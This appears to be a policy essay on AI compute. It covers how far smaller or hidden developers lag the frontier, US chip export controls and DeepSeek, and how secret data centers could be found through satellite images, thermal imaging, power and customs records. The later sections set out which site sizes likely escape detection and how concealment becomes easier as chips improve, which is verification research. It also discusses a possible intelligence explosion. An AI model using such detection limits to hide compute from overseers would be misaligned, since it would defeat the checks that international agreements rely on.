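Other gains depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3×10^16. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports these experiments and attributes most of the past decade's pretraining gains to changes that help more as runs get larger. The many smaller improvements it tested together reduce compute needs by less than a factor of ten. Its conclusions extend to 10^23 FLOP but its experiments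 stopped at 10^18, so they rely on a 100,000-fold extrapolation.

If this is right, a smaller developer gains less from new methods than the leader does. The disadvantage is slight for past innovations, because 10,000 H100e can perform 10^23 FLOP in eight hours, but a method that pays off only above 10^27 FLOP would be out of reach.

Most of the values of g given as plausible in these sources are between 3 and 16, though I would not rule out lower or higher values. Across that range, a party with a tenth of the leader's compute is ten months to two years behind.

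### Lags in practice

In practice, developers behind the frontier have stayed closer than that. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about 8 points on its index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has since shown longer lags on particular skills. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs, and in October they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Because Chinese companies produce the leading open models, these lags give a fair idea of how a party with less compute has done.

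A lag measured in months can make the follower look closer than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts back from an open model's release to the first closed model that scored at least as high. By this measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, but it scored 51 on a different index when the best closed model scored 60.

A lag of four months doesn't fit the formula, because compute needs would have to fall a thousandfold a year for a developer with a tenfold disadvantage to stay that close. Part of the mismatch comes from measuring the lag with public tests, which developers can prepare for. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some of the services that run open models for private testing may make them look worse than they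 are. Even with a lag of eight months, compute needs would have to fall more than thirtyfold a year.

Distillation probably explains some of the rest, since it lets a developer skip work that the formula assumes it must repeat. Release dates also matter, because Epoch counts from the day a closed model comes out, and a leader may have used the model internally for months by then.

A hidden project would probably lag by more than the four to seven months that open developers have achieved. Those developers rent chips abroad, recruit openly and learn from customers, and Epoch's average is based on the best of many competing developers. A project that avoids its rival's models to stay secret also loses some of the benefit of copying.

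A model behind the frontier can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open model that trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An intelligence service might want such a tool regardless of what the leader's newest model could do. A small compute stock is enough if "a system that matters" means one like this, but while the race continues it is not enough to match the rival's best system.

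### What a single run leaves out

The training times in the first table cover only the final run, so they underestimate how long a whole project would take. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the final run used less than a quarter of research compute, and at OpenAI less than a tenth. With those proportions, a project with 10,000 H100e would need two and a half to six months to produce a model like Kimi K2.5, and at least 2.4 years to produce one like GPT-5, which would be badly outdated by then. The project could take less time if it borrowed ideas from other developers, or more if some runs failed.

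A hidden project has a modest advantage because it has no public to serve and can use all its compute for research and development. A project with 10,000 H100e has an R of 174 when compared with OpenAI's whole stock at the end of 2025, and an R of 87 when compared with the half that OpenAI used for research and development. With g at 10, the smaller ratio shortens the lag from 2.2 years to 1.9.

Running the finished model also takes chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. A few thousand chips should therefore be plenty for a small group of analysts, but they would not be enough to use the model across an economy or an army.

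Automated AI research could make the size of the stock matter much more. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a developer with 200 times as many chips can run 200 times as many copies of the same system and give them far more compute for experiments. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader in this position could use its automated workers to improve its efficiency further. These improvements might never leave the company. The formula's weakest assumption, that the leader's methods reach the follower, would then be false.

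Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better AI researchers, and progress speeds up without any new chips. Limits on hardware would then do little to stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. The loop accelerates if doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Otherwise it fades out.

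Epoch AI reports estimates on both sides of that line. It also notes that if the most valuable new methods work only at large scale, researchers can't make fast progress without more chips, however many copies of themselves they run.

Even if the cycle needs no new chips, it needs a system good enough to start it. In an open race, the leader builds that system first and has more chips when it does. Under an agreement, the parties that comply would stop before building it, so a hidden project could be the first to do so.

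### Half a million chips against two hundred million

The secret Chinese project in one branch of *AI 2040* has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. Roughly half of that total goes to AI research and development, so the project has about 1/200 as much compute as all declared research.

In absolute terms, this is a large project. If its chips could work together, it could perform 1.5×10^25 FLOP a day, repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in about a month and reach 10^27 FLOP in 66 days. It could reach any ceiling in the four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The scenario avoids this problem by letting the ceiling on declared models rise over time, so a secret project has to overtake systems that keep improving.

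Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the Plan A scenario's text, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that even a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The term means very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI.

The lag formula is a much cruder tool than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows what such an estimate depends on. Imagine a dangerous system that would take all the declared research compute in 2029. The secret project could build it once needs had fallen 200-fold:

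| Yearly fall in compute needs | Time until 500,000 H100e are enough |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.3 years |
| 16-fold | 1.9 years |

The project would be held off for a decade only if the compute it needs fell by no more than about 1.7-fold a year, which is slower than almost any estimate of recent progress. The scenario's planners try to slow the decline by restricting research on new algorithms. They let declared models improve mainly through more chips, because a secret project could use leaked algorithms but not the other side's chips. The long delay is believable only if these restrictions work. The secret project's own researchers wouldn't obey them, though they would have relatively little compute for testing ideas.

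A skeptic can also object that compute needs may fall by much more than 200-fold. By one common but very rough guess, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, about as many as a single H100. Thirty years at that rate comes to about 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100e could perform in about three days. Learning with so little compute may therefore be possible in principle, but we can't tell from this comparison when anyone will work out how, and it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before those thirty years began.

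Astral Codex Ten lists the steady fall in the hardware needed to train a dangerous system among the main risks to any agreement restricting compute. Once ordinary academic hardware could train such a system, the parties could no longer rely on verification, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered machines. The post predicts that cheap measures will slow the fall, but says that stopping it entirely could require authoritarian-seeming controls or a general slowdown in economic progress. It proposes achieving the agreement's goals within a few decades.

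The delay also depends on the size of the declared stock. If an agreement dismantled most of the world's AI chips, it would remove most of the research that could leak, but any chips that escaped would make up a larger share of what was left. With 5 million H100e left for declared research, the declared stock would be ten times the size of a hidden stock of 500,000, instead of 200 times. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, that would cut the delay from almost five years to about two.

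## How export rules have changed the pace of catch-up

The lag formula, ln R / ln g, takes the leader's compute advantage R as given. American export controls are meant to increase R. If they work well enough, a secret catch-up fails on its third premise, at least in an open race, because the weaker party's chips become obsolete before it has narrowed the gap.

The formula also gives an estimate of the delay. Doubling R adds ln 2 / ln g years to the lag, which is about seven and a half months if compute needs fall threefold a year and three months if they fall sixteenfold. To add a full year, the controls would have to divide the weaker party's compute by g, which is three in the first case and sixteen in the second.

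### The rules by date

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It has changed them often.

| Date | Action | Effect | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip controls | Ended sales of the A100 and H100 | The A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | New limits on speed and density | Ended sales of the A800 and H800 | The H20; rented chips abroad |
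| December 2024 | Memory controls | Ended sales of high-bandwidth memory | Existing stockpiles |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing with national quotas | None, because BIS never enforced it | Rented chips abroad |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Stopped H20 sales for about three months | The H20 again, from that summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the H200 and AMD's MI325X | Reopened sales of chips at least as fast as the H100 | Newer chips stayed barred |
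| November 2026 | Controls on remote access | Requires licenses for large rentals abroad and for sales to more countries | Small rentals; recommendation systems |

The chip rules depend on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed, slowed the links between chips, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

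A year later, BIS dropped the link-speed test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS replaced it with performance density, a chip's score divided by its area. The same rule extended license requirements to 43 countries, to stop chips from reaching China through third parties. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lighter of the two tiers of control began.

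BIS also extended its advanced chip license requirements to companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent company. The requirement took effect in November 2023, but years later many firms were unsure whether it still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed that it did.

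The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted the world's countries into tiers, with few limits on 18 close partners and quotas for most others. It also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) objected that the quotas covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of how buyers used them. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule.

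Those quotas would have limited how many chips went to the countries where Chinese companies rent them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. After dropping the quotas, BIS left this route largely open for another eighteen months. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it did warn suppliers to treat training models for Chinese companies as a red flag for military use.

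### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies use but do not own. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million.

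The limit of 12 million equals about 760 H100s, based on that chip's score. At 35 percent of peak speed, they would need more than eight months for a training run like Kimi K2.5's. Tencent's contract in Japan, for the equivalent of about 37,000 H100s, is nearly fifty times the limit. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for ordinary software and small experiments, but a data center would need a license to provide it with a frontier training cluster.

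BIS wrote several provisions to block the obvious ways around the limit. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. An operator that bought chips to serve other customers needs permission before using them to serve Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that access through an intermediary also counts, and that if a data center operator can't identify who owns its customers, the exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping.

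The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia has said it will apply the rule worldwide and require some AI data centers abroad to use a tool that verifies where their chips are.

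The license requirement has a large exemption. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that the requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next. Chips that run such a system can also train a language model, so the exemption works as intended only if data centers know what their customers are doing with the machines. A customer training a model covertly has a strong reason not to tell them.

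BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already barred these rentals. If so, the Southeast Asian contracts that most observers considered lawful broke the rules from the start. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats the claim as a retroactive ban. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything to its user. The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because BIS's announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

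Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule could end most of the large rentals or very few.

### What Washington licensed and what Beijing allowed

While BIS was closing some routes, it reopened direct sales. President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 for China in December 2025, and BIS published the terms the next month. According to the Federal Register (2026), exporters could sell China no more than half as many units of a product as they shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment in the United States. The American government was to receive 25 percent of the revenue.

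In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that BIS had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD received approval for all 197,000 they requested between them.

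An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, and AMD's chip is somewhat faster, so the approvals cover at least 879,000 H100e. That is almost a third of the compute available to Chinese companies, by ChinaTalk's estimate. The 3.4 million requested exceed that entire estimate. The requests suggest that Chinese demand for American chips is far from satisfied, although companies may have asked for more than they expected to receive.

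Few of the approved chips have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had clearance by May 2026 but had received no chips, and that a Commerce official described the shipments in July as very few. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October, and less than half that in the previous quarter. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, sales over the two quarters come to roughly 100,000 chips, about an eighth of what BIS approved. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones.

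Chinese policy accounts for part of the shortfall. After the United States let Nvidia sell the H20 again in 2025, in return for 15 percent of the revenue, Beijing told companies not to use it, citing security concerns. Some analysts saw this as a bargaining tactic to get a better chip, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*. When the better chip, the H200, was on offer, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed. The officials considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing first allowed H200 sales between May and July 2026, about half a year after Washington had.

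Critics in Washington objected to who received the licenses. More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies now on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military, a share that Chris McGuire, a former official, called "astonishing". But Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on the list when BIS approved their licenses, apart from a brief listing in February that the Pentagon withdrew. Tencent, which was already on the list, accounts for 17 percent of the approved chips.

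### What a shortage does to a developer

Export controls can slow a developer even when it still gets chips. They raise costs by adding fees, middlemen and the extra engineering that weaker chips require. They also delay projects. A company that planned an H200 cluster when Trump cleared the chip would have waited more than half a year for its first delivery, and by late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest line.

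The chips that arrive are spread among many owners. A company that asks for 950,000 chips and gets 75,000 can still train a good model, but it can't build a cluster as large as the biggest American ones, and it can't borrow Tencent's chips to make up the difference.

A developer with half the chips it wants will usually protect the training run for its next model and cut back on experiments and on serving users. Outsiders can see the model but not the ideas the developer never tested, so benchmark results probably understate the harm.

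Companies short of AI chips can rent them abroad within months. After 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Smuggling is about as quick but brings in fewer chips at a time. Building a domestic chip industry takes many years. Developers can also learn to do more with each chip, and DeepSeek is the best-known example.

### DeepSeek

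DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s (roughly 3,200 H100 equivalents) before the first export controls. For V3, released in December 2024, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule.

The H800's weakness is its slow links between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers designed the training process around this limit. According to the company's technical report, they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication and scheduled data transfers to overlap with calculation. The model also uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, which reduces the amount of computation.

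The same report puts the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, and it uses the assumed rent instead of the chips' purchase price. Many commentators nevertheless took it as the cost of matching American developers. If the final run used 9.6 to 22.6 percent of research compute, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, all the compute behind V3 would have cost about $25 million to $58 million at that rent. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later gave for R1, its reasoning model, covers only the additional training on top of V3.

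DeepSeek has not published a full account of its hardware. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, many of them H20s. If that is roughly right, the cluster that trained V3 contained about 4 percent of those chips.

Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result, because their training methods and their use of data were each about half as efficient. Within months, DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the chip-hours Meta used for Llama 3.1. Liang had an interest in saying publicly that his company was short of chips, but as a Chinese executive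 he had little reason to flatter American policy.

The shortage was easiest to see after R1 became popular. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for its API because it didn't have enough servers. It resumed almost three weeks later.

Supporters and critics of the controls both cite DeepSeek, whose V3 matched strong American models using chips that BIS had tried to make inadequate. V3 is poor evidence about how a tighter rule would have worked, even though its success looks like a failure of the controls. DeepSeek bought its A100s before there were any controls, and BIS's first rule was written in a way that let Nvidia lawfully sell H800s for a year. American developers could also read DeepSeek's report and apply the same methods to far larger clusters.

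### Whether the controls work

Some supporters of the controls say they already hold China back and should be tighter. Anthropic's *2028* argues for this, and in December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, made a similar case against the H200 sales. Media reports had said Trump approved the sales partly because of Huawei's progress. In a letter described in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar replied that Huawei had made that progress with a chip it obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip, which would depend on Chinese factories, to be a step backward.

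Huawei's output since then partly supports him. It is making almost twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, but most of them use either slower or foreign memory. But if controls were holding back Chinese models as much as Chinese chips, the models should be falling steadily further behind. The evidence for that is weak, because the lags of four to seven months measured during 2026 come from different kinds of test.

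Heim expects the controls to limit the scale of Chinese AI more than the quality of its best models, and much of the work by Epoch AI and ChinaTalk fits his view. If he is right, the gap in test scores should be small and the gap in compute large. The figures are consistent with this, since the United States has about seven times China's compute but the best Chinese models are less than a year behind. DeepSeek's shortage of servers and the requests for 3.4 million chips also fit his view.

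The compute shortage now mainly affects customers, but it would begin to affect model quality too if the best models came to depend on running enormous numbers of experiments. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute, and so would AI systems that do research.

Other critics argue that the controls backfire. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that keeping American companies out of China protects Chinese chipmakers from competition and strengthens them abroad. He argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. By late 2025, some American officials had accepted a version of this argument and hoped that sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would slow China's move to its own chips. Nvidia would profit from the policy Huang recommends, just as Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

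Chinese chipmakers have grown since 2022, which is consistent with Huang's argument, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had collapsed before the H200 sales. Yet Huawei's chip output in 2026, measured in computing power, is still expected to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Chinese firms have gained a protected home market more than independence, and they can't yet supply that market.

Chip sales since 2025 partly test the idea that trade creates dependence. When Washington offered the H20, Beijing told companies to avoid it, and when the H200 was offered later, Beijing took months to decide how many to let in. The Chinese government seems to want its own chip industry whether or not the United States sells chips, so licensing is unlikely to stop the effort. Huang could reply that Beijing became so determined only after the controls began, and that no buyer would rely on a supplier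 whose government changes the rules every few months. No one can know how Beijing would have acted without the first controls. Sales might still slow domestic chipmakers by taking some of their customers, because Chinese companies have been much keener on American chips than their government has.

### Estimating the effect

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how much compute China would have had without them. No comparable country went without controls over the same years, and the controls were never steady. They came after companies like High-Flyer had already stocked up on chips, and the first version let Nvidia sell near-equivalents of the restricted chips for a year. Huawei got millions of dies from TSMC, and smugglers brought in hundreds of thousands of finished chips. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*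 (2022), a summary written days after the first rule, correctly predicted that further significant changes were virtually guaranteed.

The effect of the controls can still be estimated roughly. In late 2023, Nvidia said that China and other affected countries had accounted for 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. If, without controls, China had 20 percent of the world's AI compute and the United States had 62 percent, instead of 10 and 72, R would be about 3 instead of about 7. On that assumption, the lag formula implies that the controls have added nine months to China's lag if g is 3, and less than four months if g is 16.

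Those delays are about as long as the whole lag in recent measurements. Either the controls account for most of China's distance from the frontier, or the formula overstates how much compute matters to a follower that can copy. The second explanation is probably at least partly true, since developers behind the frontier have consistently stayed closer than the formula predicts. The assumed 20 percent could also be too high, because Chinese companies have smaller budgets than American ones and everyone has faced a shortage of chips.

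By the same arithmetic, the H200 dispute looks smaller. If all 879,000 approved chips arrived, they would raise China's compute by almost a third and shorten its lag by one to three months. They would matter more to a company like Tencent, whose 150,000 chips would be four times what it rents in Japan.

### Whether the gap can close

China's compute would have to grow as fast as the world's to keep R constant. If the world total grows 2.6-fold in a year, China's compute, which ChinaTalk puts at 2.8 million H100e, would have to increase by about 4.5 million. Three sources would add about 1.3 million: 880,000 from Huawei's 2026 production, about 100,000 from the H200s that seem to have arrived, and 330,000 from smuggling at its average rate for 2024 and 2025.

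The other 3.2 million would have to come from smaller Chinese chipmakers and from chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that about a million chips have been rented so far. Of these routes, only renting could have expanded quickly enough, and BIS restricted it in November. If nothing filled the gap, R would grow about 1.8-fold in a year, which would add two and a half to six months to the lag. This estimate is closer to an upper limit on the rule's effect than a forecast, because enforcement could be weak and BIS could issue many licenses.

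A hidden project within China would do worse than the country as a whole, because it would have only part of the national stock of compute and couldn't easily rent more. In an open race, then, the third premise looks weak for a project that aims to match the frontier, but it holds for one that aims for a particular capability and can accept being a year or two late.

The controls also make concealment easier. When Nvidia sells H200s under license, the American government knows the buyer and the number of chips. It has no such record for chips that are smuggled or made by Huawei. By pushing buyers toward those sources, the controls reduce China's total computing power but leave a larger share of it unaccounted for.

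The chips China already has would matter most under an agreement that stopped the frontier from advancing, because the rate at which China can add chips would no longer decide the outcome. Nvidia sold China roughly 116,000 H800s before October 2023, slightly more than the larger example stock of 100,000 H100 equivalents. If these H800s were gathered in one place and kept running, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in under ten months, enough to reach the highest ceiling in the four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

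## Finding a hidden data center

A secret project with its own site has to power and cool thousands of chips and staff the site until the work is done, without its rival learning where it is. The rival's chances of finding the site depend partly on what information it can get. In an open race, it can use satellites, trade and financial records, spies and informants, none of which need the other side's permission. Wasil and colleagues call these "national technical means", a term from arms control. An agreement could also give the rival access to inspectors, electricity records and a register of chips.

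### What a satellite image shows

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the fans and measure their diameter to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From that they work out how much power the computers use and roughly how many chips there are.

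The method works well on sites that analysts already know about. At a Google building in Omaha, it gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of the computing equipment's electrical capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. Estimates can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

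Epoch AI uses this method for a public catalog of AI data centers. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the catalog with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide. A year later, the catalog covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of computing equipment, still mostly in the United States. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites in the catalog held 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent.

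That 45 percent is a poor guide to the chance of finding a hidden site, because Epoch learns about most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and then uses images to confirm them. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch found them by searching the county for buildings like one it knew in Indiana. Epoch does sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, its analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers, though nobody was trying to hide them.

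The catalog also focuses on large sites, and Epoch says it probably misses many below 100 MW. A site with 10,000 H100e would use about a tenth of that power. A few large buildings are hard to assess too. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, although Epoch expects this to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, images showed construction yards at a data center site five months before the company announced the project. The company said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed that workers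 hadn't finished the foundations.

Photographs taken from an airplane also exposed a breach of local rules at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but the photographs showed 35. Observers knew where to look in Memphis, as they did in Ajman, and both sites were far larger than the smallest hidden projects considered here.

Infrared images may help reveal a data center in a building that looks ordinary. Wasil and colleagues think they are particularly promising because the heat is hard to mask. But each pixel in a thermal image from the Landsat 8 satellite covers about 100 by 100 meters, and a data center with 10,000 H100e can fit into 2,000 square meters, a fifth of one pixel. A newer commercial satellite has a resolution of 3.5 meters, which is fine enough to examine a suspicious building, but an analyst would still have to decide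 which buildings to examine.

### How small a site can be found

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested how well software could recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, his classifier identified every site above 10 MW in its sample. It missed four sites of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, which seem to have been the only ones below 10 MW.

This is weak evidence for a 10 MW threshold. If the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the classifier's limit could lie anywhere in that range. The sample was also so small that even if the classifier had found 20 out of 20 large sites, it could still miss up to 14 percent of such sites, at 95 percent confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their scale limit is based on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

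They also give a physical reason to expect a limit in this region. Large cooling towers and water-cooled plants are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, and smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as other buildings. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters stands out.

| Size of site | Power | What is visible outside | Data centers of at least this power worldwide |
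|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too big for the building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable if nobody disguises them. They think disguised sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They put a rough upper bound of about a million chips on any hidden cluster, because analysts can probably trace most other chips to an owner. They don't estimate how likely a disguised site is to escape detection, and they say the subject needs more research.

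The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent secret effort would have 20,000 to 280,000 H100e, a range that overlaps heavily with the sizes Koopmanschap and Barten are least certain about. A project at the low end would have a reasonable chance of escaping a satellite search. One at the high end would be larger than Horinger, whose capacity Epoch AI estimated partly from satellite images, and could hardly go unnoticed on a single site.

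The limit depends on power use, so the number of chips that can stay hidden varies with the hardware. Huawei's current chips need about twice as much electricity as Nvidia H100s for the same computing power, so a party with only those chips would reach the limit with about half as many H100e. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that AI chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site with the newest chips would hold about four times as much computing power after three years, without any additional cooling equipment for a satellite to see.

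Better training methods have a similar effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a system that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,000 in two years. A project that size would have only the sort of cooling equipment found on a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before any other part of enforcement.

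### Sites under the sea

An agreement's negotiators might worry about data centers in places that satellites can't photograph, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model there with 100,000 H100e. Cooling would be easy, and existing undersea power cables can carry more than the 150 to 200 MW such a project would need.

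Maintenance would be much harder underwater. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. A technician on land can clean a fiber connection or plug a part back in, but an underwater operator would need a lot of spare equipment or a way to make repairs inside a sealed capsule. Microsoft's trial off Orkney ran 864 servers for two years with a failure rate of less than one percent, but it had no AI chips, and the company has since ended the project.

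Teague and colleagues conclude that only a state with ample resources could build a data center underwater, that doing so would take a lot of money and time, and that it would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency. The site would be hard to detect once it was running. Building and maintaining it would be easier to notice, because the work depends on a small number of shipyards and about 60 cable-laying ships, whose movements outsiders can follow. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites a much less likely way to break an agreement than sites on land.

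### Electricity and paper records

Most commercial buildings use less electricity at night, but a data center's demand hardly changes. A power company could search its records for large, steady loads, but it would also find many that have nothing to do with AI, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The mines average 75 MW each, so a 10 MW data center would be small by comparison.

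Electricity records are therefore most useful for checking a site that has attracted attention for another reason. A building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a small factory deserves a closer look. The records also give a rough estimate of how much computing a site could have done. Ten thousand H100s in a 14 MW facility would perform 10^25 FLOP in 33 days and use about 11 GWh. But a foreign rival can't normally see a power company's records, and they leave out any power a site generates itself.

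Construction leaves records too. In the United States, backup diesel generators need air-quality permits, which often list the number of generators and their power. Applications for gas turbines may include building plans and the owner's name. Epoch AI relies heavily on such documents, but notes that local governments differ in what they publish, especially outside the United States. A state running its own secret project can withhold these documents entirely.

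Customs and bank records can show that a developer or state has acquired more hardware than its known buildings can hold. Wasil and colleagues propose comparing a region's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centers, and requiring banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware. Banks already alert American authorities to suspicious payments, and one report in the early 2010s exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million.

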